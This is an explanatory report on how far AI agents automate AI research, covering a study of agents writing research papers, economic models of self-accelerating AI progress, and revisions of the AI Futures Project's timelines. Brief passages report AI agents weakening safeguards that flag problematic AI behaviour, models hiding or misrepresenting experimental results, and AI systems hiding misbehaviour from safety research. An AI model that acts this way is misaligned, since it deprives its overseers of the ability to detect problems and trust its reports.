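The result comes from only one method, which is a small sample. The standard is also demanding, because Epoch AI chose a technique that had succeeded, and most ideas that human researchers try fail. A score of 15% means that the agents fell well short of a good published result, not that they did 15% as well as an average researcher would have with the same time and money.

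### Two unpublished papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test of AI agents on complete research projects, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when tables of data have changed so much that a model may no longer handle them well. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and separate credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission.

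The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines, ran hundreds of experiments and typeset complete papers. People fixed one bug in the software around the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for a clearer rewrite. Of the 11 collaborators who had made predictions about this beforehand, nine expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

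The research itself was poor. The authors gave the agents' papers a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The agents started with sensible hypotheses, close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. In the persona project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

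Better feedback alone would not have been enough to fix the agents' work. The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human authors later criticised. Kirgis and colleagues report that the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they should have changed the experiments. Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, the agents showed no sign of having hidden or misrepresented results, and if anything, they gave up attractive claims too readily.

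The study covers only two papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the submissions, and they might have preferred their own approach. These limitations matter less when the work is this weak. A rerun of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own coding tool, reproduced nearly every failure, so the failures probably weren't specific to one model or its software.

The AI reviewers' criticisms are also a reason to think the weakness may not last. If a program can reliably recognise bad research, developers can use its verdicts to train AI systems, much as they use proof checkers in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues could not tell whether the reviewers had this ability, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have judged both papers correctly.

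### Assistance without autonomy

OpenAI's researchers value their agents highly despite the failure rate. In a survey of 101 staff, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its members, to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In another poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, but staff would be unlikely to answer this way if the agents mostly wasted their time.

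An agent that fails half the time can still save work if its failures are quick to spot. Suppose a researcher gives an agent ten three-hour tasks, spends 20 minutes per task writing instructions and checking the result, and must redo five from scratch. The total is a little over 18 hours instead of 30. If the writing and checking took an hour and a half per task, the researcher would save nothing. TechRadar reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes, so how much they help may depend on how long checking takes.

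Research ideas still come mostly from people. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them said they worked out ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that a person had the main idea, but it worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

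This division of labour affects control because people see what an agent was doing when they have to step in to help it, and they step in less often as agents finish more tasks alone. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that researchers who are less hands-on could lose the detailed knowledge of their systems that they need to find errors. An agent can also do damage without good research judgement. In October, OpenAI disclosed that two internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour, according to EconoTimes.

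### How the results could fit with a doubled growth rate

A company's models could improve twice as fast on benchmarks even if its agents still fail at independent research. People would choose the ideas, and agents would build and test them much faster. This would double the growth rate only if engineering had been a major bottleneck, with more good ideas than staff could try. Much of the progress would also have to come from raising measurable scores, which agents do well, rather than from the open-ended work they failed at in the NeurIPS projects. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the companies knows how much of frontier development is each kind of work.

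OpenAI's experience suggests that heavy use of agents does not always double the pace of capability growth. Its internal version of the capabilities index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. That is 17% faster, whereas METR estimated a 90% increase at Anthropic. The two companies' indices are not directly comparable, and most of the growth in OpenAI's use of agents came after May, too late to affect the average much. But Anthropic's larger increase may also have causes that were absent at OpenAI. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it, but leave open how much came from AI.

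Testing whether AI performance on real research keeps pace with benchmarks would require a fixed set of messy tasks, graded by experts and repeated with each new model. OpenAI's usage data can't provide this test while its researchers keep changing what they delegate. Kirgis and colleagues plan to extend their method to more papers with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the grades rise from one generation to the next roughly as benchmark scores would predict, the present failures are mainly temporary. If the grades stay near 1 and 2 while the benchmark indices climb another 15 or 30 points, a year of benchmark growth will have added much less to AI's ability to do research on its own than the indices suggest.

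## Economic models of AI that speeds up AI research

AI agents now speed up parts of AI research, but people still choose most of the ideas. Economists have modelled what would happen if agents did a growing share of the research, so that each improvement in AI made them better at producing the next one. In these models, whether growth accelerates depends on how much extra research better AI provides and how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Over a single year, the initial speed of the process usually matters more than either factor.

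### From Good's argument to an equation

The mathematician I. J. Good made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

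"Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument ignores difficulty. A machine that is twice as good at research but faces problems four times as hard makes slower progress than its predecessor did. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, companies have needed ever more research to keep growth steady. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe this. A common form of it is

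dS/dt = k · R^λ · S^(1−β)

Here S is the level of software, which doubles when a developer can reach the same capability with half the training compute. The left side, dS/dt, is how fast software improves, R is research effort, and k is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ (lambda) reflects crowding. If λ is 1, doubling research effort doubles the speed of progress. If λ is 0.6, doubling research effort multiplies the speed by only 2^0.6, or about 1.5, because some researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by S gives the growth rate of software, k · R^λ · S^(−β). If β is 0.5, each doubling of software lowers the growth rate by 29% unless research effort rises.

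When people do the research, R grows only as fast as a company can hire. If AI does all of it, R rises with S. In the simplest version, software that is twice as good supplies twice as much research effort on the same chips, so S can take the place of R:

growth rate of software = k · S^(λ−β)

When λ/β is above 1, the exponent is positive and the growth rate rises as software improves. The rate stays constant when λ/β equals 1 and falls toward zero when λ/β is below 1.

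Cunningham and colleagues call growth above the threshold a self-sustaining acceleration, and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that go to infinity in a finite time. They avoid "recursive self-improvement" as a technical term because writers use it differently. Some mean any feedback from AI to AI research, while Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it for a system that can design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic says it has not reached that stage and does not consider it inevitable. Progress would slow down even at a fully automated laboratory if λ/β were below 1.

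### One year of feedback

Suppose AI has taken over the research, λ is 0.6, and the first doubling of software takes three months. That is about 2.5 times as fast as the historical rate Cunningham and colleagues use, which is a tripling every year, or a doubling every 7.6 months.

If β is 0.5, λ/β is 1.2 and each doubling takes 7% less time than the one before. The first four take 3, 2.8, 2.6 and 2.4 months, and the year ends halfway through the fifth. If β is 0.8, λ/β is 0.75 and each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, so software doubles about 3.4 times in the year. The table shows the same calculation for a slower and a faster start.

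| First doubling | Starting speed (historical = 1) | Doublings in a year, growth fading (β = 0.8) | Constant growth (β = 0.6) | Growth accelerating (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| 3 months | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.5 months | 5 | 5.7 | 8.0 | 11.1 |

With a three-month first doubling, the difference between accelerating and fading growth is about one doubling by the end of the year. Halving or doubling the starting speed matters more. Whether growth accelerates or fades makes a comparable difference within the year only if the start is very fast, because there are then enough doublings for small changes in the growth rate to add up. Over three years, these changes add up even with the three-month start, giving 7.4 doublings if growth fades, 12 if it stays steady and 23.5 if it accelerates. The accelerating curve reaches infinity after 45 months.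 No software can be infinitely efficient, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

In Epoch AI's data, each doubling of effective compute, which combines software with training compute, corresponds to a capability gain of about 4.5 points on the ECI. The software doublings in the three-month row would therefore add 15 to 20 points. Training compute has historically grown four- to fivefold a year, and continued growth at that rate would add about ten more, for a total of 25 to 30. This method is at least roughly right, since at historical rates of software and compute growth it gives about 17 points a year, close to the 15 that Epoch AI measured.

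*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease, to describe a similar threshold. When the number is above one, the effects of an improvement grow from one development cycle to the next, and when it is below one, they weaken. A company could cross this threshold before anyone saw an acceleration, and it could also progress very rapidly without crossing it. In the table, for example, software that starts slowly and accelerates completes 2.1 doublings, while software that starts fast and fades completes 5.7. The faster growth that METR measured at Anthropic is therefore not enough to tell which side of the threshold the company is on.

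*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden of the research group Forethought, models AI progress using the initial speedup from automating AI research, the ratio λ/β and a limit on how good software can become. Davidson and Houlden guessed there was about a 60% chance that this automation would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year through software alone, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years.

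At the ECI's recent rate of 15 points a year, three years of progress is 45 points, or ten doublings of software. In the table, only growth that starts at fivefold and accelerates reaches ten doublings. Forethought's estimate therefore depends largely on the assumption that full automation would bring a sudden, large speedup. Estimates of how much AI sped up research at Anthropic in 2026 were well under twofold, but they are for agents that assist people, so they are weak evidence about full automation.

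### Estimates of the ratio

Nobody can observe λ and β directly, but past growth contains information about their ratio. When software grows at a steady rate, rising research effort must exactly offset the rising difficulty of ideas. In the equation, this means that λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of S, so

λ/β = growth rate of software / growth rate of research effort

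with both growth rates in logarithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort has tripled each year, because both research staff and chips have grown about that fast. Their main estimate of software progress is also a tripling, which puts the ratio at exactly 1. They list other estimates of software progress too, and the next table shows the ratio each would give with the same growth in research effort.

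| Yearly improvement in software | What the estimate covers | Implied λ/β |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
| 2.5-fold | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | All stages of training | 2.1 |

The estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. Better data on training compute would narrow the range, but outsiders have had little such data since 2024.

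The ratio describes full automation under simple assumptions. For the current situation, in which AI does only part of the work, Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities: the ratio, the increase in research effort from one more ECI point, and the ECI points gained from better software. Growth keeps accelerating on its own if the product exceeds 1. They assume the ratio is 1. The third quantity is 6.5, the number of points gained when effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). One more ECI point therefore has to increase research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

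Their estimate of the actual figure is a 9% rise in researchers' productivity per point. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent, Claude Code. At that time, AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold uplift, which over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues consider fourfold very likely too high. Kwa's central estimate of a 2.5-fold uplift would give about 6% per point. These figures measure only researchers' productivity, so the company's total research effort would rise by less.

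The conclusion that AI research was below the threshold depends heavily on the ratio of 1. If software improves tenfold a year, the ratio is 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7%, which is below 9% but above 6%. Averaging over 16 points also obscures any recent increase, and the value of a point has probably been rising. By October, Anthropic's staff estimated their uplift at twice their figure for Mythos 5. Taken literally, that doubling would meet the 15% condition if the newer model were less than about five points better. The surveys cannot establish that the company has crossed the threshold, but they are a reason not to apply the 9% figure to late 2026.

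Another way to estimate how research effort responds to capability is to look at spending. If a company divides its budget efficiently, the response equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Older studies estimate that factor at between 0.15 and 0.3. For the response to reach 15%, a company would have to spend half its research budget on running AI if the factor is 0.3, and all of it if the factor is 0.15. No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. That share may not stay small, since OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

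Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham presented the paper in July in a short METR note of the same name, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They describe the numbers as "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Their reading is fair because, although the calculation makes a self-sustaining acceleration unlikely for the period up to spring 2026, too many of its inputs are changing to conclude much from it about 2027.

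### The shortage of chips

AI systems that do research need chips to run experiments as well as to run themselves. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. They also cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows 3.3-fold a year, which is slow compared with a workforce of AI agents that could multiply a hundredfold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson treats the need for computing power to run experiments as one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software.

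How serious the shortage is depends on how easily extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists describe this with a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [a · L^ρ + (1 − a) · E^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is human or AI research labour, E is compute for experiments, and a is the weight of labour. The exponent ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − ρ). In the table, labour and compute have equal weight, and labour increases 100-fold while compute stays fixed.

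| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.83 | 6.0 times | 32 times |
| 1 | 10 times | None |
| 2 | 30 times | None |

Below an elasticity of 1, research effort has a ceiling. As research effort nears that ceiling, further software improvements add little to it while ideas keep getting harder to find, so growth fades whatever λ/β is. The ceiling also limits the initial speedup, which matters most over one year. At an elasticity of 0.67 and λ = 0.6, even unlimited AI labour would raise research effort at most fourfold, making software progress at most 2.3 times as fast (4^0.6).

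An elasticity of exactly 1 imposes no ceiling but makes the threshold harder to reach. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill worked through this case in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They put yearly growth, in logarithms, at 1.3 for research compute, 0.85 for staff and 1.1 for software. If staff were the only input, λ/β would be 1.1/0.85, or 1.3, and automated research would accelerate. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, effort grows by 1.15 a year and the ratio drops to 0.96. With a fixed stock of chips, better software raises only the third of effort that comes from staff, so the relevant ratio is about 0.32. Counting compute as an input therefore changes the prediction from accelerating progress to clearly slowing progress, based on the same historical data.

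Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. If a company shifts its spending heavily towards chips when they become cheaper relative to researchers, the two are good substitutes. Whitfill and Wu estimated that they are good substitutes in their basic model, but poor ones in a second model that allowed for the growing size of frontier experiments, so the evidence does not settle the most important number in the dispute. To measure it, Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, or, as a less expensive option, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice as much of either.

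People who expect a software explosion reply, among other things, that the ceiling depends on how scarce labour is at the start. The table assumes that labour and chips matter equally now, but companies have been adding chips faster than researchers. If a company had today's chips and only one slow researcher, adding researchers would help far more than the table allows. Companies today may be closer to that position than the table assumes.

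Another reply is that better researchers need fewer experiments. They can choose tests more carefully, catch faults before a run starts and stop failing runs early. Better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs, so a doubling of S lets the same chips train twice as many models of a given capability. This helps only if results from small experiments reliably hold for large models, and some training methods show their full benefit only at large scale. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, software improvements raise capability only up to a limit set by the available training compute, and further improvements have no effect until more chips arrive.

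That pattern may have arisen because chips were abundant. Companies whose compute was growing quickly had much more reason to look for methods that work at large scale than for ones that make the most of small runs. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have the opposite incentive, as many university laboratories already do. Past data cannot show how well they would succeed at finding such methods.

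The supply of chips can also grow, because more capable AI brings in revenue and investment that pay for more of them. This feedback loop could sustain an acceleration even where software improvements alone could not. It is slower, though, because making chips and building data centres takes time. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026. Most of the chips that matter for growth within one year are already in place or on order.

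### Time, coordination and the remaining human tasks

Some delays would remain even with unlimited chips. In the basic equation, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. Adding engineers to a robot factory, no matter how many, will not double its productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find, install and test an improvement, usually over several rounds. AI research also has steps that must happen in order. For example, each step of a training run depends on the one before, so more chips allow more runs in parallel but don't necessarily make any single run faster.

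If a frontier model takes three months to train and each generation must help design the next, at most four generations fit in a year. The equation assumes that every improvement reaches the researchers immediately, so it overstates how quickly the gains compound. The delay is shorter for improvements that don't require a new model, such as better tools for agents or software that runs more copies of a model on the same chips. Developers can also update an existing model through further reinforcement learning without repeating its pretraining.

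A large AI workforce also has to avoid duplicated work. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may be worth much less than a thousand different people. But they can start with identical knowledge and share code and results immediately. Trammell expects a large one-time gain in how much research can be done in parallel when AI replaces human researchers. After that, progress depends on how fast coordination methods improve. If they keep up with the workforce, the usual result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion takes longer. If they only sustain ordinary exponential growth, research stays faster but doesn't accelerate indefinitely. Few people have measured which of these cases applies.

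Tasks that only people can do impose a simpler limit. If AI finishes half of a project instantly and people do the other half at their old speed, the project goes twice as fast. If AI does 90%, it goes at most ten times as fast. Judging which ideas are worth pursuing is the task most likely to remain with people, and AI agents' poor results on whole research projects suggest that it was still a serious limit in 2026.

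The same arithmetic applies to the parts of a training system. Suppose two processes each use half the compute, and AI improves only one of them. Even if that process came to need no compute, the total would only halve. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, code that uses chips at 50% efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which AI quickly makes the improvements it is good at finding, and progress then slows until it learns to make others. A spurt could easily last a year, and a developer would then have as little time to adapt its safeguards as in a true explosion.

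An experiment by METR shows this kind of exhaustion on a small scale. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They found cheap improvements at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors cost about $2,500 for each 1% speedup, and their returns diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run on a problem that many people had already worked on, so agents may run out of ideas more slowly on other problems.

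An acceleration could also remain narrow. The feedback needs only AI that is good at improving algorithms, and that skill could grow rapidly while skills that are harder to measure lag behind. Safety research may lag because, as Chan and colleagues point out, it is harder to measure than capabilities research, partly because AI systems might hide their misbehaviour. AI could then double the pace of capabilities research without doubling the pace of safety research.

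## The AI Futures Project's forecasts and the record of other forecasters

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has tried to forecast when AI could accelerate AI research, which economic models don't predict. Its founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, worked on policy at OpenAI until 2024. In April 2025 the group published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027, and it has since published four major revisions. The first moved its dates later, and the next three moved them earlier. In November 2026 everyone who wrote the latest revision thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

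### The milestones

The group forecasts several milestones, which press reports often confuse. One is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. People might still decide what to build and which experiments to run. The group calls skill at those decisions "research taste."

A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) also has that skill. A company would rather rely on an SAR alone than employ a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. A Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. Superintelligence, the next level, is much better than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task.

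For each milestone, the forecasters give a spread of possible dates, and the median is the date by which they think it has a 50% chance of being reached. The most likely year is usually earlier than the median, because the spread has a long tail of late dates. In August 2026, for example, Eli Lifland's median for AC was January 2030, and he gave a 10% chance that it would come by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070.

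### Five versions of the forecast

| Version | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid 2028 | Mid 2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The superhuman coder is a slightly stronger version of AC. SAR is a harder milestone than AC, so the forecasts moved further than the last row shows. Before November, Kokotajlo's median for SAR was the end of 2028 and Lifland's was about 2030.

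In the original scenario, AI passes the human level around the middle of 2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the group was writing, but he still considered 2027 the most likely year. Other members had later forecasts. The article suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80% of the futures the group thought possible.

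In December 2025 the group replaced its forecasting model with one that put full automation of coding three to five years later. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gives the new model's medians as May 2031 for full automation of coding and July 2034 for superintelligence, and attributes the delay to limits on power, data centres and chips. The group said the main reason was instead that it had lowered its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated (AI Futures Project, *AI Futures Model*, 2025). METR estimated this speedup at Anthropic eleven months later.

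Newspapers treated the revision as a retreat from a prediction. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* described a delayed "doom timeline", though it also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the group's dates had been later than 2027 from the start. The AI Futures Project replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that its members had never been able to predict a specific year with confidence.

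By April 2026 both forecasters had moved their dates for AC about a year and a half earlier, mainly because AI agents had improved at coding faster than they expected, as they explain in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). METR's enlarged task suite showed faster growth, and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the trend. Claude Code was also earning $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

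The August revision was smaller. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added two ways to estimate when AC would arrive and judged that AI was progressing at 70–90% of the speed in the original scenario. Brendan Halstead, forecasting for the first time, predicted that AC would arrive in January 2029. The large change came on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic.

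### How the model turns measurements into dates

The group's model estimates how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder, then simulates how long developers will take to reach that level. At first it estimated the required capability only from METR's time horizons. In April, Kokotajlo cut the model's estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and the 80% time horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years of human work to one.

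A simplified calculation shows how much these changes matter. A working year is about 2,000 hours, and Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, so an Automated Coder would need a horizon 500 times as long, or about nine doublings. Nine doublings take about 49 months at the old pace and 36 at the new one. Requiring a horizon of three working years instead of one would add 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new pace. Together, the two changes bring the date forward by about 22 months, close to the year and a half by which Kokotajlo's median moved.

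The weakness of this method is that nobody knows what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Forecasters also disagree strongly about whether later doublings will come faster. In August the group therefore began to favour coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the group assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially:

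months until AC = T × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

T is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo estimated a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. The fraction is then 19/1, so reaching AC takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The next table shows how the date changes if one input changes.

| Inputs | Date of AC |
|---|---|
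| Kokotajlo's estimates | May 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| Uplift of 1.2 now | May 2029 |
| Uplift of 32 needed for AC | September 2028 |

All these values are defensible. Anthropic's staff surveys imply the shorter doubling time, once adjusted for Mythos Preview being ahead of the company's trend. An uplift of 1.2 is the top of the range METR found in a study that it thought was biased downward. The full model's median uplift at AC is 32. That model also lets AI speed up its own development, which is one reason its dates can be earlier than the table's.

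The third method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. A forecaster who guesses that an Automated Coder will arrive when revenue is ten times today's would therefore place it 15 points away, or about a year at the industry's recent pace. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

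The three methods gave nearly the same date when Kokotajlo supplied the inputs, and he took this as a reason for more confidence. It is a weak reason because he chose the inputs for all three. The group acknowledged that its members might have favoured numbers that confirmed their existing views, although they had tried to choose the numbers before looking at the results.

### How much the November update depends on METR

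Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, name METR's report as the largest single reason they changed their minds. METR's figures put Anthropic's growth at 1.9 times the old rate, with about 80% of the rise due to AI. AI alone would therefore bring growth to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). The group says this puts the speedup from AI five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August it had judged the speedup to be far behind.

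This was unlikely according to the group's own model. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which gave the fastest progress, the model had given a less than 4% chance of a speedup of at least 1.7 by November 2026. The group then tried several ways of forecasting SAR.

| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report, exponentially | Mid 2028 |
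| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method gives the earliest date and depends most directly on METR. The authors simulated many futures with the model and kept only those in which AI's speedup in November 2026 matched METR's figure. In the few that remained, AI tended to be already about as good as a median human researcher at choosing experiments. When the authors also required a speedup of only 1.2 in May, the date moved later, because most of the remaining simulations had a higher speedup that month.

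Discarding the other simulations makes sense only if METR's estimate is about right. If METR would report a speedup this large 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it was not, the report would raise the probability of a real speedup from 4% to only 25%. Lifland and colleagues conclude instead that their model was wrong, although they have not established why. Their conclusion is reasonable because the rise in Anthropic's code output also suggested a substantial speedup. But METR would not have been surprised by a growth factor as low as 1.3, which would leave the February date with little support.

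The uplift reported by staff and Anthropic's automation figures do not depend on METR's estimate, and they suggest a date between late 2027 and mid 2028, well before Lifland's previous median of 2030. The forecast would therefore probably have moved earlier even without METR's report, though by less. But these figures also come from Anthropic, so most of the evidence is about one company.

Outsiders cannot check the most important part of that evidence, because Anthropic removed it from METR's published report. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thinks the report "is missing too much". METR's Ajeya Cotra agreed that the debate urgently needs far more concrete evidence, and better evidence.

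Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, changed his forecast only slightly after reading METR's report, because he had already concluded from the companies' statements that research was accelerating. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also worries that some people now expect superintelligence in 2027 when it is only a possibility. Treating it as a possibility fits the evidence better than firmly expecting it in 2027, since small differences in the rate of acceleration move the date by many months.

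### The time between milestones

The time between milestones matters more for control than the date of any one of them, because it is the group's estimate of how long a developer would have between handing AI research to its systems and facing systems that outperform its experts at everything.

In *AI 2027*, this period was less than a year. Superintelligence comes 38 months after AC in the medians that 一色 reports for December 2025. The April revision moved the forecast dates for AC and TED-AI earlier by about the same amount, so the gap between them hardly changed.

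In August the group began to account for the time needed to train a new model before its improvements take effect, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts. Halstead also set a minimum gap of six months between AC and TED-AI in a quarter of the simulations, because the model might have missed some steps. A reader noted in a comment on the AI Futures Project blog that Kokotajlo's probability of TED-AI by the end of 2027 fell from 25% to 23%, even though his median date for AC had moved earlier.

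The November authors' estimates of the chance that TED-AI arrives before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. A TED-AI would also be better than people at AI research, so they expect an SAR to arrive first or at the same time. Suppose an author gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 and TED-AI a 50% chance. If SAR does arrive by then, the chance that TED-AI does too is 50/70, or about 71%. Even if SAR were certain to arrive by then, the group's lowest estimate would still imply a 35% chance of having both by the end of 2027.

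The group therefore thinks AI could go from replacing AI researchers to replacing nearly all office workers within months. METR's report contains no direct evidence for this, because it covers a period when people still chose most research directions, and the time between the two steps depends on what happens after they stop. The shortage of chips for experiments could make that time considerably longer. Naam also argues that benchmark-based forecasts already overstate what agents can do in real research.

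### Who underestimated AI progress

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The table gives some of the results.

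| Forecast | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score (Todd) | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark (Todd) | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon (most forecasters) | 3 hours by end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI (most forecasters) | 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined (superforecasters) | $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
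| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company (*AI 2027*) | $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

Todd's FrontierMath forecast was more optimistic than most but still far too low. The largest miss was also in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. Their median answer was around 2054, but OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

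Leaders of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, but only slightly. According to Todd, things they said would happen in six months usually took six to 18 months. A threefold delay would matter much more over longer periods, since something predicted to take two years could take six. Todd's forecast that frontier companies would be earning $225 billion a year by the end of 2026 may also prove too high. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

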